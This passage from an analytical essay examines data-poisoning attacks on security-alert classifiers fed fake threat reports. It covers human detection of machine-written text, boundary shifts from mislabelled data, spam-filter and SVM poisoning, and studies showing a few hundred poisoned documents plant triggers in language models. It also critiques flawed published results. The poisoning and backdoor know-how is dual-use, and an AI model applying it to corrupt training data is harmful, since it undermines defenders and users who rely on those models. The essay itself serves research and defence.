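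Pietrzak and colleagues gave the same 100 texts to four general-purpose chatbots. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 87% correctly, Claude Sonnet 4 85%, Llama 4 66% and GPT-4o 52%. The texts therefore contained clues to their origin that people missed but two of the models detected without special training. The test was hard because it used the most realistic fake texts, though an attacker could also select the most realistic ones.

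Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected*, also adapted a language model to security text, but recruited their readers through crowdsourcing. The readers could not distinguish generated threat intelligence from the genuine kind, whether or not they had a background in computer science. *AuthRank* describes this as people being unable to tell "regardless of their background", which is broader than the original finding, since someone can know computer science without ever having assessed a threat report. The evidence on working professionals still comes from the ten in the 2021 study and the ten analysts in Poland's 2025 study.

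### Security experience or experience with chatbots?

Research on other kinds of writing mostly shows the same weakness. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to identify machine-made text, images or voices. Only two of the 24 estimates for text were clearly above chance, and neither involved technical writing. Average accuracy was 58% across the personal statements, essays and academic manuscripts. In one study, 21 security professionals judged phishing-related content and got 57% right.

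The review probably makes people look somewhat worse at spotting machine-written text than they are, because Ramos calculated the confidence intervals from the number of readers and ignored how many texts each one judged. In one study, two people who assess applications to a physical therapy programme identified machine-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. Under Ramos's method, that result is not clearly better than chance because the sample size is two.

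Some readers are very good at spotting machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, had people read 300 articles, half of them machine-written. Five participants often used language models for writing or editing. On the first 60 articles, they caught an average of 93% of the machine-written ones and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human-written ones, a sensitivity of about 3.3. Four others, who never used language models or used them only for tasks other than writing, had a sensitivity of about 0.1, although their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5, close to the skilled readers' 4.39. Over all 300 articles, the majority vote of the five skilled readers was wrong once.

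*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) supports this with a larger sample. Participants who frequently used language models averaged 87.6% accuracy on about 9,000 examples in several languages.

Experience with machine-written prose seems to help readers spot fakes, rather than experience with the subject. Russell and colleagues found that their skilled readers knew which words and sentence patterns the models overused, and treated small grammatical errors as a sign of a human author. The security professionals who looked for mistakes in 2021 took them as a sign of a fake instead. They had also had little chance to learn how models write, because chatbots were not yet in common use. Today's analysts might therefore do better, especially if they write with chatbots. Using one only to summarise reports may not help, since people who used language models only for tasks other than writing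 did poorly.

This skill may not carry over fully to security texts. The articles in the study were ordinary non-fiction from American publications, up to 1,000 words long, and a post the length of a tweet contains fewer clues. Readers who have learned the habits of older models can also miss text from newer ones. One of the five skilled readers caught 93% of the paraphrased GPT-4o articles, but only 17% of those by the newer o1-pro, and none after the researchers had told o1-pro to sound more human. The group result held up because the other four readers compensated, but few security teams can have five people read every alert. All the models in that study are now about two years old.

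A larger difficulty is that many organisations use AI to draft genuine threat reports, so an analyst who rejected everything that sounded machine-written would reject real warnings. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked people to rate news texts on separate scales for whether a machine wrote them and whether they were legitimate. Machine-written and human-written texts received nearly the same ratings on both scales. However, about 98% of the texts were machine-written, so the comparison rests on few human-written ones.

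### What the reviewers of the imitation texts decided

Shafee and colleagues also used human reviewers, but to flag imitation texts that did not resemble security writing. Three people with experience in security research and threat intelligence each read a third of the 11,074 texts, knowing that all of them were fake. They judged the language, the terminology and the overall impression, and rejected 1,340 texts, or 12%.

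Shafee and colleagues say they told reviewers the texts were fake so that the reviewers would not check facts online, and they describe this arrangement as conservative. It would be conservative if the reviewers had been deciding whether each text was genuine, since a forewarned reader is harder to fool. But the reviewers were judging whether the texts looked like real reports, and a reader can agree that a text does while knowing it is fake. Their approval therefore does not mean that they believed the texts.

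Shafee and colleagues then used the same verdicts in place of the pipeline stage where an analyst confirms or rejects an alert. They describe the 9,402 texts used for retraining as having "passed the human validation". They acknowledge the substitution as a limitation, and say they lacked the resources for a separate group of analysts and were not testing whether experts could detect fakes.

The substitution matters because an analyst has to decide what to do about a report, not just whether it looks like one. A reviewer can truthfully say that the earlier invented notice about sorting drafts by colour in Fernleaf Mail resembles a vulnerability notice, but it gives an analyst nothing to patch, block or investigate. An analyst who reads it carefully should be able to reject it without looking anything up. One who skims hundreds of alerts might still approve it because it looks right, but no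 one has measured how often that happens.

The poisoning attack depends on working analysts approving texts with no security content, but neither experiment measured how likely that is. In 2021, Ranade and colleagues used false reports, for which "positive" is the correct label, so an analyst who believes one does not add a wrong label to the training set. Imitation texts would add wrong labels, but the only people who reviewed them knew what they were.

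The retraining experiment used all 9,402 texts that the classifier had accepted and the reviewers had kept, as if analysts had approved every one. If analysts approved only one in ten, about 940 would reach the training data, or about 94 if they approved one in a hundred.

The review process also had weaknesses as a quality check. Only one person reviewed each text, so we can't tell how often two reviewers would have agreed. Each reviewer had almost 3,700 texts to read, which would take about ten hours even at ten seconds per text. Shafee and colleagues mention fatigue as a possible source of error.

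### Tired analysts may become too strict or too lenient

Real analysts also work through long queues. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from security operations centres, the units that monitor an organisation's networks and respond to alerts. The paper also summarises earlier research in which analysts faced more alerts than they could handle, many of them false, and spent much of their time checking them by hand. Some of that research links the burden to burnout and missed attacks. In one study it cites, however, participants did not consider false alarms a main problem and had more trouble with organisational matters, such as managers' focus on metrics.

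Most alerts in such a centre come from monitoring software, so fake texts would add to an existing workload. At one minute each, the 9,402 imitation texts that got past the classifier would take one analyst 157 hours to review, or about four working weeks. Grouping similar texts would reduce the time, and an attacker might not send them all at once.

Analysts could respond to a flood of fake reports by becoming more suspicious. Shafee and colleagues expect repeated false alerts to erode trust in the classifier, although they did not test this. Loth and colleagues report that their participants' accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 texts and declined after about 30, when people increasingly answered "fake". That finding needs checking because the paper's numbers conflict. Loth and colleagues state that each of 1,054 participants judged at least five texts, which would make at least 5,270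 judgements, but they report only 2,318.

The formulas for sensitivity and bias show what growing suspicion would do. The example below assumes an analyst with a sensitivity of 1, which is higher than either group of professionals achieved from text alone. Its most lenient setting is the bias of the 2021 participants.

| Analyst's leaning | Bias (c) | Genuine warnings approved | Fakes approved |
|---|---|---|---|
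| Lenient | −0.71 | 89% | 58% |
| Neutral | 0 | 69% | 31% |
| Suspicious | 0.50 | 50% | 16% |

The suspicious analyst lets far fewer fakes into the training data but discards half of the genuine warnings. This hinders an attacker who wants to poison the classifier, but one who wanted to hide a real attack would have succeeded without changing the model. Sending many fake reports to poison a classifier could therefore make it harder to poison, because the analysts may become stricter.

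Overworked analysts could also approve whatever the software passes. The people Thurner and colleagues interviewed had begun to worry less about false alarms and more about staff missing attacks because they relied too much on language models. Most rejected using these models to detect attacks or analyse incidents, but valued them for routine work such as summarising threat intelligence. A summary could make fakes harder to spot, because replacing the original wording removes the clues that skilled readers use. The interviewers had not listed data poisoning among the risks to discuss, but participants repeatedly raised it. The study required all 25 participants to have used language models before, so other security staff may be less alert to the problem.

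## How do wrongly labelled examples move a decision boundary?

How much an approved imitation text changes the retrained classifier depends on where the text lies relative to the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the classifier switches from one label to the other. Most of what happens is visible in a classifier with one input feature, where the boundary is a single point on a line.

### A classifier with one input

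Suppose that x measures how much a text resembles security writing. The training set has a genuine security texts, spread along the line with density p₁(x), and b ordinary texts with density p₀(x). An attacker adds m imitation texts with density q(x), and analysts approve them all. Near any point x, the ratio of positive to negative labels is then a p₁(x) + m q(x) to b p₀(x). An ideal classifier, flexible enough to learn these ratios exactly, picks the more common label at each point, so its boundary lies where the two are equal:

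a p₁(x) + m q(x) = b p₀(x)

*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, a 2013 paper, similarly treats each labelled class as a mixture of the true class and contamination from the other. In this section, the contamination instead has its own density, q, because the attacker writes texts that don't resemble ordinary ones.

The counts in this example are Shafee and colleagues': 20,207 ordinary tweets, 11,074 security tweets and 9,402 imitation texts. The positions are invented. Each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 0 for ordinary tweets, 4 for security tweets and 3 for imitations. Dividing the boundary equation by the curve for ordinary tweets gives

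11,074 e^(4x − 8) + 9,402 e^(3x − 4.5) = 20,207

Without the imitations, the second term disappears and the boundary is at x = 2 + ¼ ln(20,207/11,074), or 2.15. Adding them moves it to 1.70, found numerically. This shift raises false alarms on ordinary tweets, the part of their curve above the boundary, from 1.6% to 4.5%, and lowers missed threats, the part of the security curve below it, from 3.2% to 1.1%.

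The direction of this change doesn't depend on the invented positions or on having only one input. Extra positive labels can turn a mostly negative region into a mostly positive one, but never the reverse. So an ideal classifier retrained on approved imitations would raise more false alarms but wouldn't miss any more threats. The classifier that Shafee and colleagues retrained also missed many more genuine warnings, so this theory alone can't explain their result.

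### Random mistakes and concentrated ones

Wrong labels are common in training data, and many do little harm. Suppose careless reviewers flip 20% of all labels at random. At a point where the true share of positives is s, the share of positive labels becomes 0.2 + 0.6s, which is one half exactly when s is one half. So the ideal boundary does not move, a property that *Label Noise* (2024) calls immunity.

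If reviewers instead mislabel 20% of the negatives and none of the positives, the share of positive labels becomes s + 0.2(1 − s). This share reaches one half at s = 0.375, so the boundary moves there, but the classifier still ranks texts in the same order. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), which concerns particle data, explains that the only remaining difficulty in this case is finding the right threshold.

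Imitation texts cause more trouble because they are concentrated in one region. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that mislabelling leaves the ideal classifier unchanged if and only if the most common label at every input stays the same. In the worked example, that condition fails between x = 1.70 and x = 2.15. At x = 1.9, security tweets make up 27% of the original texts, so the correct label is negative, but after the attack 66% of the texts there are labelled positive.

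The next table shows how the same number of mislabelled texts affects the boundary from different positions.

| 9,402 texts added as positives | Boundary | False alarms on ordinary tweets | Missed threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.15 | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| Ordinary tweets, centred at 0 | 1.99 | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| Imitations, centred at 3 | 1.70 | 4.5% | 1.1% |
| Imitations, centred at 4.03 | 2.00 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

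Mislabelled ordinary tweets move the boundary only about a third as far as imitations centred at 3, because most of these tweets lie where correctly labelled negatives far outnumber them. According to *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026), how hard it is to learn depends on how much of the data lies near the boundary.

The last row is closer to the published experiment, in which the specialised network accepted 97% of Shafee and colleagues' texts. The original classifier in the worked example would accept only 80% of imitations centred at 3. For it to accept 97%, the imitations must be centred at about 4.03, almost exactly where the genuine warnings are. The boundary then moves by 0.15 instead of 0.45.

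Theorists also study label errors that are harder to handle than random flips. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) compares models in which mistakes become more frequent near the boundary and one in which an adversary chooses which labels are wrong. All these models change only the labels. In the feedback loop, the attacker chooses the texts and the analysts supply the wrong labels, so guarantees proved for label noise don't automatically apply.

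### Threats labelled as harmless

Wrong labels in the other direction cause missed threats. If the training set contains m threat-like texts of density r(x) labelled negative, they go on the other side of the equation:

a p₁(x) = b p₀(x) + m r(x)

With 9,402 of these texts centred at 3, the boundary moves from 2.15 to 3.34. The classifier then misses 26% of genuine threats, while its false alarm rate falls to 0.04%. A team that looked only at false alarms would think its classifier had improved.

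The feedback loop adds only positive examples. If a team also trained on the alerts its analysts reject, it could create the reverse problem, because analysts made suspicious by a flood of fakes would label some genuine warnings negative. Even correct rejections could do harm, because labelling a fake report negative trains the classifier to reject security text.

Malware research provides some evidence for the reverse case. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) tested classifiers on malicious files altered to avoid detection. In one set of tests, the unpoisoned classifier let 26% of them through. As the poisoned portion of the training data increased from 0.1% to 20%, the share of altered files that got through rose fairly steadily in most settings, while performance on other files hardly changed. In two settings, poisoning mostly improved detection.

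*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* reports that two language models, after training on mislabelled alerts from the user Alice, dismissed all 100 of her malicious test alerts. Both scored 82.7% on the general test. The paper interprets this as a hidden blind spot in an otherwise useful model, but the result may not support that interpretation.

The scores suggest a simpler explanation, that both poisoned models may have stopped detecting malicious alerts from anyone. Before any training, one of the models, Qwen3 4B, scored 17.3% on the general test and labelled none of Alice's alerts benign. A model that called everything malicious would do the same if 17.3% of the test alerts were malicious. On that test, a model that called everything benign would score 82.7%, exactly what both poisoned models scored. The paper doesn't give the detection rate for other users' malicious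 alerts, which would settle the question.

### Why a text that the model already accepts changes it little

The boundary equation describes the end of training. To see how individual texts affect a model on the way there, take logistic regression, which represents a text as a list of numbers x, multiplies them by weights w and converts the total into a probability p that the text is positive. For a text with label y (1 for positive, 0 for negative), the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is

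(p − y) × x

Training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, by an amount proportional to the error p − y, where p is the model's predicted probability that a text is positive and y is its label (1 for positive). An imitation text labelled positive has an error of −0.03 if the model scores it at p = 0.97, −0.5 at p = 0.5 and −0.97 at p = 0.03. One text scored at 0.03 therefore moves the weights about as much as 32 scored at 0.97, if the texts are otherwise similar.

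By the same arithmetic, the reverse case is very damaging. A threat-like text with p = 0.97 that is labelled "negative" has an error of 0.97, so the model has to change a lot to fit it.

Neural networks follow a similar rule. Every adjustment starts from the error p − y, which then passes through several layers. An imitation that the network only just accepted would therefore pull much harder than one it scored at 0.97. Shafee and colleagues report how many imitations the specialised network accepted but not the scores it gave them, so we don't know how strongly they pulled on it.

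A team may retrain from scratch, so that the new model starts without having accepted anything. The argument still holds approximately. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, consider a smooth loss with a well-defined best solution θ₀ on clean data. When a small share ε of the data is poisoned, the best solution moves by about

−ε H⁻¹ g

Here g is the average gradient of the loss on the poisoned examples at the clean solution, and H is the curvature of the clean loss there. If the clean model already fits the poisoned examples, g is small and the new solution lies close to the clean one, regardless of where training began.

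Halder and colleagues also prove that the added loss on clean data normally grows with ε² in such cases. The worked example shows why a small amount of poison adds few errors. The original boundary produces about 675 errors on the 31,281 genuine tweets. Adding 940 imitations centred at 3 moves the boundary to 2.07 but causes only 9 more errors, because the drop in missed threats nearly offsets the extra false alarms. Adding ten times as many imitations causes about 351 more errors.

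The worked example also left out the fact that only texts the classifier accepts can reach an analyst. If the attacker can add only the imitations above 2.15, nothing changes below that point, and the ideal boundary doesn't move. On this theory, the 9,402 accepted texts would not have changed an ideal version of the classifier, so any damage must come from differences between real and ideal classifiers.

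### What simple models add

A real model can't adjust every region separately. For example, a simple model might describe each class with one bell curve and assume that both curves are equally wide. If the only imitations in its training data are those above 2.15 from the group centred at 3, they pull the average of the positive class from 4.0 to 3.7. The boundary then moves to 1.85, although the labels below 2.15 haven't changed. False alarms double to 3.2%, and misses fall to 1.6%.

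The boundary of such a model can also move in the opposite direction. If the imitations resembled typical security writing even more than the genuine warnings do, and were centred at 6, they would raise the average of the positive class to 4.9. The boundary would move to 2.46, and the model would miss 6.1% of genuine threats. Positive labels can therefore increase misses when a model is too simple for its data. This effect probably matters less for the specialised network, because the gradient rule gives little influence to texts that a model already classifies as positive with high confidence.

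Experiments on images also suggest that the type of model affects how much wrong labels reduce accuracy. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) trained three classifiers on 8,000 images of handwritten digits and replaced up to 20% of the labels with random wrong ones. At the 20% level, accuracy fell from 90% to 83% for logistic regression and from 84% to 79% for a linear support vector machine. The accuracy of a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees, fell only from 94.8% to 94.0%. They used a single random seed, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the linear models and the forest is large.

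That flexibility didn't protect the forest from a concentrated attack. When the poisoned digits all had a small white square and the same wrong label, the forest learned the association perfectly, and its accuracy on clean digits fell by at most half a percentage point. A flexible model can keep mistakes local, which limits the overall damage but also lets it learn a specific false rule.

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) studies poisoning that causes errors on a whole group of similar inputs, without a special mark to trigger them. It suggests that groups close to the boundary may be easier to shift than those the model classifies confidently. In an extreme case from *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025), changing two labels out of thousands made a linear classifier classify one particular image as a "4". *Fragile Giants* (2024) warns that findings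 about model size and hidden triggers don't necessarily apply to attacks on groups, so it is unclear whether a larger threat classifier would be safer.

### What class balance and repeated retraining add

Imitation texts also change the balance of the classes. Positives made up 35% of the original training set, and adding all 9,402 imitations raises their share to 50%. Shafee and colleagues attribute their classifier's decline mainly to this change and the growing number of wrong labels. But the change in balance alone should have made the classifier label more texts positive. Even if the extra texts had been genuine warnings with the same bell curve as the others, the ideal boundary would have moved from 2.15 to 2.00. The shift in balance therefore helps explain additional false alarms but not additional misses.

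Class balance also affects whether a team notices the damage. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) relabelled 48 trucks as cars in the training data of a vehicle classifier, which was 0.5% of all the examples but about one in six of the trucks. The classifier then misclassified 95.7% of trucks as cars, yet its overall accuracy was still 87.6%. The paper points out that misclassifying every example of a class can lower overall accuracy by at most that class's share of the data, here about 3%. Similarly, if warnings about one product make up 1% of a security team's test texts, missing all of them lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point.

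Repeated retraining gives an attacker more chances. The 2014 paper *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* already names classifiers that are retrained on data collected during use as possible targets. In the worked example with imitations centred at 3, moving the boundary to 1.70 raises the share of imitations the classifier accepts from 80% to 90%. The classifier also accepts more ordinary tweets, and any that a tired analyst approves will push the boundary further in the next round.

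This feedback has limits. A classifier that accepts 97% of the imitations at the start can accept only slightly more, and the genuine texts collected in each round reduce the fakes' share of the training data. But if the team retrains on its whole archive, old fakes stay in the training data until someone removes them.

### Early attacks on spam filters and support vector machines

Researchers studied this kind of retraining in email long before they studied it in threat intelligence. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed an organisation retrained the filter periodically, for example every week, on the mail it received. The attacker sent spam filled with words common in legitimate mail, and the filter learned from these messages correctly labelled as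 spam.

SpamBayes gives each word a score based on how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. Before some smoothing, the score is

S / (S + H)

where S is the share of spam messages that contain the word and H is the share of legitimate messages that do. Suppose that a training set has 5,000 messages of each kind, and a word occurs in 9 legitimate messages and 1 spam message. Its score is 0.10. If 101 attack messages contain the word, the score jumps to 0.92. For a word that originally occurred in 450 legitimate messages and 50 spam messages, the same attack raises the score only from 0.10 to 0.25, because there is more clean evidence to outweigh.

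When attack messages made up 1% of a training set of about 10,000, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The attacker's share of the text was much larger than 1%, because the attack messages were extremely long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, or about 86% of the total. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge this difference between the share of messages and the share of words.

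They also tested a narrower attack meant to block one particular message. It changed how the filter classified 60% of the target messages when the attacker could guess only 30% of their words.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, showed that a single mislabelled training example could sharply raise a classifier's error rate. A support vector machine places its boundary to leave as wide a gap as possible between two classes. Biggio and colleagues trained one on 100 images of two handwritten digits, then added one mislabelled image that they had adjusted step by step to cause as many errors as possible. In the runs they illustrate, the error rate rose from 2–5% to 15–20%. An ordinary mislabelled digit raised it much less.

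Their attacker knew the learning algorithm and all the training data, and the training set was tiny. An outsider posting texts on the internet has neither advantage. The gradient argument is also stricter for support vector machines. Training examples well on the correct side of the boundary, which the paper calls reserve points, have a weight of exactly zero, so an imitation text that was already well inside the positive region would not move the boundary.

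### Does the number or the share of poisoned examples matter?

The boundary depends on the proportions of genuine and fake texts, not their total number, so doubling both changes nothing. More clean data would be a good defence. With ten times as many genuine tweets and the same 9,402 imitations, the boundary in the worked example would move to 2.07 instead of 1.70.

For hidden triggers in language models, however, recent work has found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training text. A trigger is a rare phrase that makes a poisoned model misbehave, while the model works normally without it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes tests on 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In every size of model, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make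 a trigger produce gibberish, but 100 were not. The largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained existing models further, and *SilentCall* (2026) supports this finding with 161 training runs on one model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples learned the trigger reliably, and neither did runs in which 750 poisoned examples made up 49% of the data. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples.

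A likely reason is that clean data never contain the trigger, so adding more clean text doesn't contradict what the poisoned examples teach about that phrase. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor in linear models and one common type of neural network. It doesn't consider whether anyone inspecting the data would notice that example.

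Further training on clean text can weaken a trigger. In one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, the trigger's success rate declined slowly when training continued on clean text alone. A team that retrains on its full archive wouldn't get the same benefit, because the old fakes would still be in the training data.

The share of poisoned data matters for some attacks. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that an attack that made a language model mention a chosen subject was as effective with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 as with 4,000 out of 10,000, both 40%. Halder and colleagues found that general damage to language models followed a power of the poisoned share, although the exponent varied with model size and training length.

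Their simplified mathematical model helps reconcile these results. When the training data contains many clean examples of every feature, they dilute the poison, and the poison's share of the data determines the damage. When it contains only a few clean examples of a feature, a single poisoned example can outweigh them. For example, in the SpamBayes calculation, the same 101 messages greatly changed the rare word's score but only slightly changed the common word's.

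*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a model needs at least n clean examples to make a particular judgement correctly, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. For a set of 31,281 texts, this limit would be about 1,000 poisoned examples for a judgement that takes 30 clean examples to learn, but only about 10 for one that takes 3,000. These figures are rough because the conjecture leaves out a constant factor. The limit is also only an upper one, so an attack that succeeds with fewer examples doesn't refute the conjecture.

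A threat classifier's false alarm rate on ordinary text probably depends on the share of fakes in its training data, since the team has thousands of ordinary examples. The number of fakes probably matters more for text about a product that the training data rarely mention, or for harmless news written in the format of a vulnerability notice. Shafee and colleagues added fakes to a fixed collection of tweets, so the number and the share rose together, and their results can't show which effect is stronger.

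## What happened when a classifier was retrained on fakes?

Shafee and colleagues retrained the specialised network for security tweets seven times, each time with more imitation texts in its training data. Its F1 score fell from 0.935 after the first round to 0.573 after the last, when it missed about half of the genuine warnings. However, the published numbers contain errors, and missed warnings rose, whereas the simple theory of wrong positive labels predicts that they would fall.

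### Seven rounds of retraining

Shafee and colleagues started with the public collection of 31,281 tweets, of which 11,074 are about security. They added the 9,402 fake texts that the network had accepted and the reviewers had kept, in batches of random size to simulate an attack that arrives at an unpredictable pace. The shares in this table are based on the assumption that they added the fakes, labelled positive, to the whole collection.

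| Round | Fakes added | Total fakes | Share of positive labels | Share of all data | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 4% | 2% | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.935 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 12% | 5% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.920 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 4,500 | 29% | 13% | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.905 |
| 4 | 1,500 | 6,000 | 35% | 16% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.860 |
| 5 | 1,242 | 7,242 | 40% | 19% | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.783 |
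| 6 | 1,492 | 8,734 | 44% | 22% | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.696 |
| 7 | 668 | 9,402 | 46% | 23% | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.573 |

The published results don't include the network's scores before poisoning. In an earlier paper, *Evaluation of LLM Chatbots for OSINT-based Cyber Threat Awareness* (2024), the same researchers, Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira, ran the same cited classifier over all 31,281 tweets and measured a precision of 0.957, a recall of 0.936 and an F1 of 0.947. Against that baseline, the first 500 fakes lowered F1 by about one percentage point and the first 4,500 by about four. GPT-4, a 2023 chatbot they had not trained on these tweets, scored an F1 of 0.941, which was higher than the poisoned network's score in every round.

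The 3,000 texts added in round 3 lowered F1 by 0.015, whereas the 668 added in the last round lowered it by 0.123, so the damage wasn't proportional to the number of fakes. The network missed 1,661 more genuine warnings in the last round than in the one before, or about 2.5 for every fake added. It may have reached a tipping point as the fakes accumulated, but repeated retraining could also do increasing damage, whatever the new texts contain. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the number of fakes and the number of retraining rounds increased together.

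### Would a real attacker reach these shares?

The last round could be reproduced in practice only if analysts approved almost as many fakes as genuine warnings. The tweets come from two periods, November 2016 to March 2017 and June to September 2018. These total about 218 days, which works out to 51 genuine warnings a day. Over the same period, the attacker would need analysts to approve 43 fakes a day. If they approved one fake in ten, 430 a day would have to reach them, more than eight times the number of genuine warnings. A team would probably notice that something was wrong with its queue, even if it couldn't tell which texts were fake.

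In the experiment, adding a more plausible number of fakes did little damage to the classifier. If analysts had approved a tenth of the fake texts, the number added would have fallen between the first two rows of the table, where F1 is one to three points below the clean baseline.

The experiment also left out the new warnings that a working team would collect between retrainings, which would dilute the fakes.

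Fakes can much more easily make up a large share of a small training set. Dionísio and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of three companies, and the training set for one of them had only 1,074 security tweets. Adding about 440 approved fakes to that set would make 29% of its positive labels fake, and adding about 910 would make 46% fake. However, that system's list of chosen accounts would have kept most strangers out.

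### The error counts and the rates don't always agree

Shafee and colleagues also report the number of misses (false negatives) and false alarms (false positives) in each round. Dividing the misses by one minus the recall gives the number of genuine warnings in the test. This number is between about 10,000 and 11,500 in every round except the fifth, which suggests that the test included all 11,074 security tweets in the collection. The next table recalculates the rates on that assumption.

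| Round | Misses | False alarms | Recall, published | Recall, from counts | Precision, published | Precision, from counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 734 | 638 | 0.93 | 0.934 | 0.94 | 0.942 |
| 2 | 921 | 910 | 0.92 | 0.917 | 0.92 | 0.918 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 890 | 0.90 | 0.910 | 0.91 | 0.919 |
| 4 | 1,508 | 1,500 | 0.85 | 0.864 | 0.85 | 0.864 |
| 5 | 750 | 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.932 | 0.79 | 0.912 |
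| 6 | 3,876 | 2,399 | 0.65 | 0.650 | 0.75 | 0.750 |
| 7 | 5,537 | 2,373 | 0.49 | 0.500 | 0.69 | 0.700 |

The counts and rates in the fifth row contradict each other, whatever the size of the test set. Recall and precision have the same numerator, the true positives, so recall can be lower than precision only if misses outnumber false alarms. The row lists fewer misses than false alarms, yet its recall is lower than its precision. With 11,074 genuine warnings, the published rates would mean about 2,550 misses and 2,270 false alarms. If the counts are right and the rates are wrong, F1 in round 5 was 0.92, and the network recovered from round 4 before collapsing in round 6, rather than declining smoothly as the published results show.

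A smaller problem is that round 4's F1 of 0.860 is higher than its precision and recall, which are both 0.85. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it can't be higher than both. Truncating precision and recall instead of rounding them could just barely explain this, but the counts give an F1 of 0.864.

The counts in the last two rounds look too tidy. The published counts for round 6, 3,876 misses and 2,399 false alarms, are what a recall of exactly 0.65 on 11,074 warnings and a precision of exactly 0.75 would give. The counts for round 7 match a recall of exactly 0.50 and a precision of exactly 0.70, although the published rates are 0.49 and 0.69. A count from a real test would match a whole percentage only about once in a hundred times, but all four of these do. Of the ten counts in the first five rounds, six end in zero, when chance would give about one.

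One harmless explanation is that someone calculated some of the counts from rounded rates or rounded them by hand. But then the counts are weak evidence about the test set, because whoever reconstructed them may have just multiplied the rates by 11,074.

If the test did use all 11,074 tweets, the network had probably seen them during training. Cross-validation would also give combined counts that cover every tweet, because researchers split the data into parts and test a network on each part after training it on the others. Shafee and colleagues don't mention using it.

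Testing a network on the tweets it was trained on can overstate how well it performs. Dionísio and colleagues trained on about two months of tweets, used tweets from the following month to decide when to stop training, and tested on the month after that, including tweets from some accounts that were not in the training data. Their convolutional networks found 98% to 100% of the security tweets in the training data but only 81% to 97% of those in the test data.

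The January 2026 revision of *False Alarms, Real Damage* did not fix these problems. It added a second chatbot, passages from threat reports and repeated runs to the evasion tests, but its results for the seven rounds are the same as in the July 2025 version. Still, both the rates and the counts show that the network performed much worse in the last two rounds than in the first four.

### Why did a network with more positive examples give fewer positive answers?

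The 2024 baseline corresponds to about 705 misses and 466 false alarms. By round 7, misses had risen to 5,537 and false alarms to 2,373. The increase in false alarms fits the boundary equation, in which extra positive labels make a classifier more likely to label a text positive. The increase in misses doesn't fit, because the network labelled fewer texts positive after training on nearly twice as many positive examples (about 7,900, down from about 10,800).

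Both kinds of error rose. Changing the threshold would have reduced one kind while increasing the other, so the network must have become worse at telling security tweets from ordinary ones.

In the July 2025 version, Shafee and colleagues attribute the misses to accumulated wrong labels that distort what the network has learned about each class. In the January 2026 version, they say the two labels were almost balanced by the end and the boundary moved in favour of the non-security class. The claim about balance is right if the fakes entered as positives, but a larger share of positives should move the boundary in favour of the security class.

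One possible explanation for the fall in recall is that the fakes were accidentally labeled as negatives in the training file. If the network can't distinguish them from genuine warnings, the best score it can give either kind is the share of positives among them, 11,074 / (11,074 + m), where m is the number of fakes. That score is 0.71 with 4,500 fakes, 0.60 with 7,242 and 0.54 with 9,402. Few warnings are lost while the score stays well above a threshold of 0.5, but once it gets close, small errors push many genuine warnings below the threshold. The published recall similarly declines slowly at first, then steeply.

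However, there is good evidence against this explanation. Shafee and colleagues describe the fakes as alerts that analysts had confirmed. If the fakes had been labeled negative, only 27% of the final data would have been positive, which is far from balanced. Reversed labels should also have reduced false alarms on ordinary tweets.

Shafee and colleagues don't say whether they trained a new network in each round or kept training the previous one. A network that continues training mainly on new texts can lose some of what it learned from old ones, and the loss could build up over seven rounds. But if the new texts were all labelled positive, the network should have drifted towards classifying texts as positive, so this loss alone doesn't explain the result.

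Automatic class weighting might contribute to the misses. Some training software gives more weight to examples from rarer classes. Under a common version of this rule, each genuine warning would lose 46% of its weight by round 7, because the positive class had grown from 11,074 to 20,476 examples. That would offset the pull towards positive answers and could add some misses, but it seems unlikely to explain missing half of all genuine warnings.

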